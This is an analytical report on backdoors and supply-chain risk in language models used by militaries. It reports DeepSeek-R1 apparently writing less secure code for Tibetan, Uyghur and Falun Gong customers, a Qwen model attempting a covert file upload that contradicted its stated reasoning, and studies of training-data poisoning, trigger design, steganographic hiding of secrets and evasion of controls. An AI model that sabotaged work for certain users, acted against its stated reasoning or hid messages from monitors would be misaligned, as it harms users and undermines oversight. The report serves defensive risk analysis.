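In an earlier study with a much larger sample, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested the downloaded 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Any effect therefore had to come from the model's parameters rather than from filters on DeepSeek's website. Booz Allen reported using both online and locally hosted models, though its representative told Fox News that it reached the Chinese ones online.

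CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination to R1 five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model rated each answer's security from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). This second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against a person's ratings of 85 of the answers.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe a customer. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

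In a more elaborate test, CrowdStrike had R1 build a website for a Uyghur group. The site's administrator panel was open to anyone, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. The websites R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but CrowdStrike found them much less severe.

The Tibet figure is less conclusive by itself than it appears. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% baseline also came from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is

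$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times 0.81}{250}+\frac{0.272\times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.0375$$

The difference of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons with the baseline. The pattern is better evidence than any single figure, because the customers who got worse code were from groups and places that the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

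CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause from the information it has, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow behavior changes its behavior on unrelated tasks. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow China's rules on political content, and R1 may then have associated words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative. Lawfare accepted this explanation. FDD (2025), the think tank where Mark Montgomery works, instead presented the study as highlighting threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage, which goes further than CrowdStrike's conclusion.

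Even if the behavior was unintended, other models can inherit it. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Semafor describes a different result from the AI company CTGT, which trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The new model acknowledged the Uyghur detention camps, although V4 Flash had denied that there was evidence of them. The two results are compatible because CTGT designed its model for financial work and did not test whether code security varied with the customer.

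### A Qwen model's attempt to contact Beijing

A more recent case was closer to what many people imagine a Chinese backdoor to be. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model examined the computer it was running on and attempted the upload, although its written reasoning indicated that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the test system had no internet connection.

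The file contained only a short piece of placeholder text. Outside researchers suspected that Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to its own servers, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. The model could have learned to save files there by default. Cohere could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate, and The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports its view that nobody outside the developer could.

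Critics also thought that Cohere might have steered the model. In a follow-up test, Cohere typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it, and some of the completions contained addresses of Alibaba servers. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains that the model may have been repeating commands common in its training data. Cohere maintains that the original attempt happened without such prompting, and it published its records and a script so that others could try to reproduce it. Cohere sells its own models to governments as an alternative to foreign ones, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

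Nobody has identified a trigger, so the incident doesn't meet the definition of a backdoor, but it shows how easily a tester could miss rare behavior. Cohere saw such attempts in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester who ran 30,000 actions would have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and would need about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance. An isolated military computer would block the upload, as Cohere's did, but an agent on a connected network might succeed.

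### What the US government has tested

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI, the AI testing center at NIST, to work with security agencies to evaluate rival countries' AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan's list of subjects included "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". CAISI has since published five evaluations of Chinese models, and none lists a search for backdoors among its findings.

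- **DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025).** CAISI measured performance, cost, security and political bias. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions that an outsider had slipped into their work.
- **Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025).** CAISI tested its abilities and its agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions.
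- **DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026).** CAISI (2026) tested abilities and cost, and judged the model about eight months behind the leading American ones.
- **GLM-5.2 (July 2026).** CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers abilities, safeguards and resistance to malicious instructions. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried could hijack the model.
- **Kimi K3 (July 2026).** CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute tested only its hacking abilities and related safeguards.

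The hijacking tests are the closest of these to a backdoor test. But an outsider can hijack a model that nobody has tampered with, and a model that resists hijacking could still contain a backdoor.

CAISI had the parameters of at least some of these models, so it could have run a scanner like Microsoft's on them. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. CAISI or an intelligence agency may have searched for backdoors and kept the results secret. The public evaluations therefore provide no evidence that Chinese models contain backdoors, but they don't rule it out.

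### Intent, political training or chance

Chance probably explains some of the smaller differences. CSET's *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code* notes that code-writing models often produce insecure code in experiments, and that measuring its security involves many interacting variables. In Booz Allen's study, MiniMax's 20% increase is about as large as Claude's 18% decrease, which nobody takes as a sign of tampering. Chance is a less convincing explanation for CrowdStrike's pattern, and for Qwen's 130% increase if it came from enough runs.

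Political training best explains CrowdStrike's results. CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking show how such training can make a model's behavior depend on context. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Booz Allen also recorded a case in which MiniMax M2.5's reasoning cited a rule against military assistance in general, not just assistance to the American military. The model then wrote the requested missile-telemetry code anyway, but the code was buggier than usual and tried to load six software libraries that did not exist.

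This explanation fits Qwen less well. A Chinese developer has an obvious reason to train a model to avoid discussing Falun Gong, but an ordinary administrator's console for an American agency is not a banned subject. Training on political topics might still have given Qwen a negative association with the US government, though Booz Allen did not test this.

Sabotage would explain why the American government got worse code, but this would be a clumsy backdoor. Booz Allen found the supposed trigger by trying an obvious phrase. The flaws also varied from run to run, so an attacker wouldn't know which ones a particular program contained, and other countries' hackers could exploit them too. An intelligence service might accept these drawbacks because ordinary-looking mistakes are easy to deny. Heim still thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted sleeper agents with these triggers,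 and suspected that the worse code was a side effect of political training.

An independent laboratory could start by repeating the comparison on downloaded copies of Qwen3-Coder. It would test a plain prompt against 20 customer descriptions, including American, French, Brazilian and Chinese agencies, and reviewers would score the code without knowing the customer. With 1,000 programs per prompt, the laboratory would have about a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the share of vulnerable programs from 19% to 27.2%, after allowing for the 20 comparisons. Generating the 21,000 programs would cost about $365 at DeepSeek's online price for V4 Pro, assuming 5,000 tokens per program, but checking the code would cost much more. If the American agencies no longer got worse code, the original result was probably due to chance.

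If the effect remained, the laboratory could try to recreate it. It would take three copies of a base model from outside China and give each the same coding lessons plus one extra set of examples:

- refusals and official answers on subjects sensitive in China, without any code
- refusals on unrelated subjects, also without code
- insecure code for American agencies and secure code for everyone else

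The third copy would have a deliberate backdoor. If the first copy also wrote worse code for American agencies and the second did not, political training alone could explain Qwen's behavior. If only the third wrote worse code for them, sabotage would become more plausible. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens would cost about $5 in computing per copy by the usual formula, so the laboratory could repeat the experiment many times and on larger models.

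The experiment could show which causes are possible, but not which one occurred at Alibaba. To determine that, auditors would need to search Alibaba's training data for insecure code paired with mentions of American agencies. They could rerun parts of the training to check that Alibaba had given them the real data.

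## Does a model's origin show who could have tampered with it?

A buyer who knows a model's developer only partly knows whom to trust, though supporters of bans and of home-built models both assume that knowing the developer is enough. Outsiders can poison training data, suppliers can leave a base model's name off a product, and developers can train models on the output of models from other countries. If auditors found insecure code in Alibaba's training data, for example, they would still have to work out who had put it there. Alibaba's staff might have written it, or the company's software might have collected it from a web page that a stranger had planted.

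### How much poison an outsider needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. A hundred documents were not enough to plant the gibberish backdoor that Fedasiuk mentions, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

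Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about one token in 36 million. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale, which is almost 60 times the largest dataset in the study.

The result also held for fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the data used to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An army that buys training examples from a contractor therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a few bad ones.

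However, producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did test whether planted behaviors survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models on example answers and human preferences. Three of the four behaviors still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish, revealing the prompt, and favoring certain products or false facts. The fourth, obeying harmful requests when a trigger appeared, did not survive. Gibberish lasted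 even when the poison was only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. That is about 2.4 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, so the Souly backdoor might well have survived too. But Zhang and colleagues pretrained their models on only about 5% of the data in a full run.

The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* would be more useful to an attacker, because it made an agent run a stranger's code on the user's computer. The more successful of its two triggers was a folder path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur in ordinary work at that company, so an outsider could target the company without access to its computers. But this took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, the researchers tested only the weaker trigger, in a single training run, and it worked on 1.4% of prompts even with 32 attempts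 at each. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a more useful backdoor would require.

A state may still be able to tamper with half a million documents. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's text, which would be up to 0.27% of one widely used open training set.

The evidence on model size is contradictory. In *Agentic Backdoors*, the success rate over 32 attempts with the company's name rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in the larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a different behavior, a preference planted through comments in public discussions. Instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.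 These models are all far smaller than the ones armies use for planning or intelligence, so neither trend is much evidence of how those would behave.

An attacker who poisons web pages can't easily choose whose models to affect. A Chinese agency that poisoned English-language pages to reach American models might contaminate Chinese models too, unless it told Chinese developers what to filter out.

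### When a supplier doesn't name the base model

The renamed Qwen model in the imaginary DepotAssist has a real commercial counterpart. Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer called Fynn found an internal label containing "kimi-k2p5" in the service's responses, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Cursor's co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss". Moonshot said the use was authorized, so only the customers had not been told.

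Cursor sold Composer 2 as an online service, so customers could not compare its parameters with Kimi's. They learned its origin only because somebody had left a label in place.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, was defending the company's claim to have built its own product when he said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from Moonshot's Kimi model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on a large dataset, mostly of code, followed by reinforcement learning. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing to train the model as Moonshot had, far more than in any of the language-model experiments on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning. A simple backdoor might not have survived that much training, but nobody has tested whether one that an attacker had optimized to survive would.

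Cursor used the same version of Kimi for Composer 2.5 in May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), and plans to train a larger model from scratch. Other companies have similar reasons to start from a Chinese model. VentureBeat writes that the most capable open models with the most permissive licenses come disproportionately from Chinese laboratories.

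The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Standard's *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. The rule would have covered Cursor's omission, but enforcing it against dishonest suppliers would require a way to identify which model theirs was derived from.

### Tests for a model's ancestor

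The Korean dispute over Upstage showed that a similarity score means little unless the analyst knows what unrelated models would score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a way to find out. The units within a layer have no natural order, so two models that started from separate random values should not have matching units in matching positions. The tester shuffles the units of one model many times and compares each shuffled copy with the other model. If $k$ of $T$ shuffled copies score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

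$$p = \frac{k+1}{T+1}$$

If none of 999 shuffled copies matches as well, $p$ is 0.001, so independently trained models would produce such a result at most once in a thousand tests. A supplier could defeat this simple version of the test by reordering the units before delivery. The paper therefore includes tests designed to withstand such changes, and reports that an earlier method did not withstand them.

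Other methods compare how models process the same questions. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal signals linked to refusing a request. In its main test, it traced all 76 derivative models, including merged and compressed ones, to the right one of six base families. But the right family was always among the six, and an army checking a contractor's model might not have the true base among its candidates.

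*TokenPrint* (2026) gives models 250 fixed prompts that test factual knowledge and compares the words that their later layers favor. For two sets of words, $A$ and $B$, the score is the number they share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Models fine-tuned from the same base scored 0.39 on average, and models with no documented relationship scored 0.22. But models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, higher than those that shared a base. A high score could therefore mean that two models were trained on the same web pages, not that one inherited the other's parameters. The researchers also tried to identify the base models of five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The right base was always among the top two candidates but ranked first only once, for an average rank of 1.8.

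It is hard to know how well these methods would work against a supplier who lies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that no independent record shows which models on Hugging Face descend from which, and treats uploaders' statements as the most reliable evidence. Researchers who rely on those statements test mainly on models whose makers were honest.

### What passes from teacher to student

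Distillation can also mix origins, because the student model may learn from a teacher made in another country. The accusation described earlier comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory in which the NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 more than six months before GPT-5 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

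If the accusation is broadly right, the Kimi family learned partly from American models before an American company built Composer 2 on it. Calling such a product Chinese or American leaves out much of its history.

A teacher model can pass some traits to a student model through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained a student model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models.

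A short calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose both models start from the same parameters and the teacher's have since changed by a small amount $\Delta$. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter. One step of training the student to imitate the teacher changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

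$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's parameters toward the teacher's. Models with different bases don't share the same $J$, so the argument fails for them.

The same calculation suggests that a fully dormant backdoor would not pass from teacher to student this way. If part of $\Delta$ has no effect on ordinary inputs, it adds nothing to $J\Delta$, and the student doesn't learn it. A student could still learn the backdoor from answers produced while the trigger was active. Chinese models trained on Claude's or GPT's answers presumably have different bases from Claude and GPT, so they are more likely to learn what the answers openly contain than any hidden trait.

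The NSA, CISA and FBI also tell American companies to "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation, to make copying less worthwhile. This falls well short of recommending a backdoor. But if companies follow the advice, some flaws in Chinese models could come from American companies, and an investigator who found one could not assume the Chinese developer had put it there.

Innocent customers could get altered answers too. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for very large volumes of requests. A defense contractor generating training data might show similar patterns. EdgeRunner's developers, for example, used language models to write and grade questions about a large collection of military documents. If an American company wrongly flagged such a contractor, the altered answers could end up in a military model.

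### A break-in at the model host

The developer's country also doesn't show who could have tampered with a model on the site that distributes it. In July 2026, a system from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models from many countries. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the break-in put a backdoor in any of those models.

A buyer who downloaded a model before July could compare the current file with that copy, though a difference might come from an ordinary update. Someone who first downloaded the model after the break-in would need a hash or signature that the developer had published elsewhere. Both checks work equally well for Chinese and American models.

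### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon has not treated American origin as reason enough for trust. On February 27, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that this followed months of argument over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans.

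The government's case was about control of a deployed model rather than a hidden trigger. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations if the company thought its limits had been crossed. Anthropic replied that it did not have the access to do either to models running on the government's own systems.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On August 27 a federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation, along with Hegseth's order that other defense contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. She found that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights and federal rules on how agencies make decisions. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's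 products from its own systems unless a court decides otherwise.

A dispute over export controls showed a vendor's power over its models more clearly. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, and restored them after the department lifted the controls on June 30. An allied army that relied on either model through Anthropic's service would have lost access for more than two weeks.

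Alibaba can't withdraw or alter a copy of Qwen that is already on an isolated military server. Any backdoor would have to be in the copy when the army downloaded it. A buyer worried about continuing control needs to know who can change the model after delivery, which depends more on the contract and the network than on the developer's nationality.

### What a developer's country does tell a buyer

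A developer's country is some evidence of motive. A rival state would benefit if an enemy's detector missed the rival's tanks, whereas a commercial developer acting alone would gain little and could lose its customers. The country also shows which government can force the developer to cooperate. This gives the US Army a reason to prefer an American model to a Chinese one. The French army has a similar but weaker reason to prefer a French model to an American one, since the US government could cut off access even if it had no wish to sabotage French weapons.

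Control of training matters most for sophisticated backdoors. A developer can edit the parameters directly, optimize a backdoor to survive fine-tuning, test the finished model and destroy the records. Someone who poisons web pages can't do these things and may never learn whether the attack worked. The undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have described require control over the model or its training, as do most of the backdoors that survived fine-tuning best. An army that fears a well-resourced rival therefore has reason to care who developed a model.

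How much weight to give this depends on the size of the other risks. Let $p_d$ be the chance that the developer planted a backdoor and $p_o$ the chance that one came from somewhere else, such as a poisoned web page or an altered download. If the two are independent, the total risk is

$$1-(1-p_d)(1-p_o)$$

Suppose $p_o$ is 1% for every model. If $p_d$ is 5% for a rival's model and 0.5% for a domestic one, the totals are about 6% and 1.5%, so choosing the domestic model removes most of the risk. If $p_d$ is only 0.5% for the rival's model and 0.1% for the domestic one, the totals are about 1.5% and 1.1%, and the country of origin makes little difference. A buyer can use either comparison only if they know who trained the base model, and Composer 2's first customers did not.

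## What an attacker would still need for a backdoor to work in a military system

A backdoor in a base model can affect a battle only if several other conditions are met. A military program has to adopt the model, and the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning and go undetected during inspection. The trigger then has to reach the model at a moment useful to the attacker, and the changed output has to alter an action before anyone notices. Skeptics doubt that all of these conditions would be met together, and for some military uses they have good evidence.

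### How the conditions combine

An attacker has little control over whether a military adopts a tampered model. They can't know in advance which programs will choose it, or whether those programs will drop it before a war starts, as the Pentagon dropped Claude. Picking a popular model improves the odds of adoption, but it also gives more people a chance to find the backdoor.

Suppose that a program has adopted the model. Using invented figures, say there is a 70% chance that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, a 50% chance that checks miss it, a 30% chance that the trigger arrives when the enemy needs it, and a 50% chance that nobody catches the bad output in time. The chance that the attack works is

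$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. Measured survival and detection rates range from almost zero to almost 100%, so the result is an illustration and not an estimate.

Multiplying averages can also badly understate the risk, because an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose that half of all attackers are careless, with chances of success at the four steps of 45%, 10%, 10% and 20%, and half are skilled, with chances of 95%, 90%, 50% and 80%. The average for each step is the same as before, but the overall success rate is now about 17%, because skilled attackers succeed 34% of the time and careless ones almost never do. An army preparing for a rival state should use the figures for skilled attackers.

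*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines AI agents that contain a dormant harmful rule in their weights, their stored memory or the software around them. For large-scale damage, the rule must be present, last until needed and be activated. The agent must also have the authority to act and a valuable target within reach, and the defenders must fail to contain the damage. A defender who reliably blocks any one of these conditions stops the attack. Matsuoka does not multiply the probabilities of these conditions, because the available experiments use incompatible scales and environments.

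The table shows how different controls would change the 5% figure, again with invented numbers.

| Control | What it changes | Chance that the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5.3% |
| Heavier fine-tuning | Backdoor survives: 70% to 50% | 3.8% |
| Filtering the model's inputs | Trigger arrives: 30% to 20% | 3.5% |
| A better scanner | Checks miss it: 50% to 30% | 3.2% |
| An independent check before action | Nobody catches it: 50% to 5% | 0.5% |

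Halving any of the four chances halves the result, so the best control is the one that can bring a chance closest to zero. The independent check gives the largest reduction here because it can work without anyone knowing the trigger. If separate software blocks a model from sending email, a backdoor can't make it send any. But not every use allows such a check, since no rule can prevent a detector from missing a tank.

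### Three military uses

How the trigger would reach the model depends on what the army uses the model for.

| Use | Route of the trigger | What goes wrong | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline drone detector | An object or marking in the camera's view | The detector misses or mislabels a vehicle | Another sensor, or a later video frame |
| Intelligence summarizer | Text that the enemy writes and the army collects | The summary omits or distorts a fact | Someone reading the original text |
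| Coding assistant | Words already in the project's files | The program contains a security flaw | Code review |

The offline detector is the hardest of the three to reach. The enemy can't send it a message, so the trigger has to appear in front of the camera at a size and angle the model will recognize. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes a test of a related attack. The researchers attached printed patterns designed to confuse object detectors to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Digital versions of the patterns had cut detection almost to zero, but the printed ones stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet. The researchers also calculated that a pattern with a 99% success rate would still let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3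 seconds, often enough to track it.

That calculation fits video at 30 frames a second, with an independent 1% chance of detection in each frame. But neighboring frames look much alike, so detections would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them. The researchers also attacked detectors that nobody had tampered with, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor can prepare the model for the trigger.

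Tests of actual backdoors have had mixed results. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that a trigger planted in one corner of the training images worked only about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions in the image. They then designed a backdoor that tolerated changes in position, size and viewing angle. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports success rates near 100% against two YOLO detectors in real-world video, and only about 5% lower at more extreme angles and longer distances. It gives the range limit in earlier work as 10 meters. Even a much longer range might be useless against the surveillance aircraft in Zhang and colleagues' scenario, which flies at 25,000 feet. The skeptics' case is weaker for small attack drones, which come far closer to their targets.

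An enemy could much more easily get a trigger to a model that summarizes intelligence, because the army uses it to read what the enemy writes. The enemy could put the trigger in a radio message or a social media post and wait for the army to collect it. Running the model on an isolated network wouldn't prevent this, since staff would bring the text in. Translating the text first might destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording, but probably not one based on a place or subject. Miyazono warns that a compromised system could omit battlefield intelligence to lure forces into a vulnerable position. An analyst who reads only the summary would have little chance of noticing the omission.

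The attacker would also need the backdoor not to activate by accident during ordinary use. In Microsoft's tests, part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor, and Reese and colleagues say a backdoor may change the output on some inputs without any trigger. In one experiment Matsuoka describes, triggers made of two or three ordinary words worked more than 96% of the time, with a false activation rate below 0.3%. If a summarizer read 10,000 documents a day, that could still mean up to 30 accidental activations a day, any of which might make an analyst suspicious.

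With a coding assistant, the attacker may not have to deliver the trigger if, as Heim suggested, the project's own files can supply it. But the flawed program still has to pass code review and enter service, and the attacker then has to find the flaw and gain access to the program.

The flaw can also outlast the model. If an army removed a suspect coding assistant in 2027, the code the assistant wrote in 2026 would stay in use until somebody replaced it. The army could find that code only if it had recorded which model wrote it.

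### When many systems share one base model

Suppose 100 military systems each face the illustrative 5% risk. If their models and attackers are independent, five systems fail on average, and the chance that 20 or more fail is less than one in a million.

If all 100 systems use the same base model, the average number of failures is still about five, but the failures happen together. If the backdoor survives in every system or in none, the same inspection covers them all, and the enemy tries to trigger them on the same day, there is about a 90% chance that no system fails. There is a 10% chance that the trigger reaches a working backdoor in all of them, in which case about 50 fail at once. In practice, fine-tuning would probably remove the backdoor in some programs and not in others, but an enemy could still plan an offensive around the shared weakness.

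Research on civilian systems also suggests that systems built from the same components tend to share failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work by Bommasani and colleagues, who measured how often separate systems exclude the same people and found evidence that shared pretrained components make this more common. These were ordinary errors, and no attacker chose when they happened.

A trigger is also more valuable when systems share a model. Matsuoka points out that someone other than the original attacker could discover the trigger, or get it from a leak, and use it against every copy of the model. Withdrawing the model might not help much, because derivative models and offline copies could remain in service.

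### Protections that don't depend on clean weights

Skeptics also argue that an enemy has easier options than a backdoor. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that, for an attacker who already has access to a computer system, ordinary hacking is often a more practical way to attack its AI components. In *FlyTrap* (2025), researchers who knew a tracking model's parameters used a printed pattern to draw a drone dangerously close to its target, with a 100% success rate in physical experiments. An army that fields a public detector with few changes gives an enemy much of the same knowledge, even if nobody has tampered with the model. Protections around the model can help against all these attacks, which strengthens the case for using them.

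Narrow permissions are most useful for agents. The army gives the model no passwords or network access of its own, and separate software approves or rejects each action it requests. The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. CaMeL, a design of this kind that Matsuoka describes, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while keeping its security guarantee. Staff also have to write the rules and make sure no action can bypass them. Permissions also can't stop misleading text. In another experiment that Matsuoka cites, a compromised model hid short secrets in ordinary-looking prose, and the receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy.

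Armies also have to switch on the protections. Matsuoka describes tests in which isolating an agent from its host computer completely stopped an attack that spread between agents, while written warnings to the model only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. None of the 82 public configurations the researchers could examine used the isolation setting.

Independent sensors help a detector more than permissions do. Zhang and colleagues note that a printed pattern would not fool radar, but a second sensor adds weight, power use and cost, which matter on a small drone. The benefit also depends on how the system combines the sensors' results. If the camera's detector misses 98% of vehicles carrying the trigger and the radar misses 10%, a system that reports a vehicle when either sensor finds one would miss about 10%, while a system that requires both to agree would miss about 98%.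 But the first system would also report every false alarm from either sensor.

Several sensors can also fail together without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues examine the 2018 accident in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser ranging killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed. The car's software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time.

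Adding a second model of different lineage forces an attacker to compromise both, but it takes roughly twice the computing, and someone has to settle the disagreements. It also protects less against ordinary mistakes than one might expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how different the models are. But Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that such findings depend on what researchers would expect from independent models, since some questions are hard for all of them.

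The effect of correlation is easy to calculate for two detectors that each miss a share $p$ of vehicles. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both miss the same vehicle is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each detector misses 5% of vehicles ($p = 0.05$), both miss the same vehicle 0.25% of the time if their misses are independent, and about 4% of the time if the correlation $\rho$ between their misses is 0.78. In the correlated case, a second detector would add little protection against fog or unusual camouflage. But the correlation could make a backdoor in one detector easier to notice. The two detectors would normally disagree on only about 2% of vehicles, compared with 9.5% if their misses were independent, so a sudden run of disagreements would stand out. This wouldn't help if both contained the same backdoor.

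Human confirmation takes staff time and often covers only some of a system's outputs. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people review the vehicles that the system reports, so nobody looks at the ones it misses. The army could have staff check a random 1% of the images that the detector marked as empty. But if ten of all the images marked as empty contained a hidden vehicle, the staff would have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one.

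People may also approve an attack before a backdoor acts. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes Ukrainian drones that can follow a target chosen by an operator through the last seconds of flight after jamming cuts the connection. If a backdoor made the drone lose its target in those seconds, the operator could not correct it. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that finds and identifies the target itself after losing contact, though he thinks armies will still need operators. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. If he is right, armies could rely less on human confirmation.

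### Evidence that would show how large the risk is

An army could start by counting how many of its systems use each base model and listing what each system may do without approval. The shared risk would be large if most of its detectors or agents were built on a few base models, and smaller if the systems used a variety of base models and could do little without approval. Miyazono's proposed pilot includes a forecast of how AI will spread through defense systems, which would help show where many systems might come to depend on the same model.

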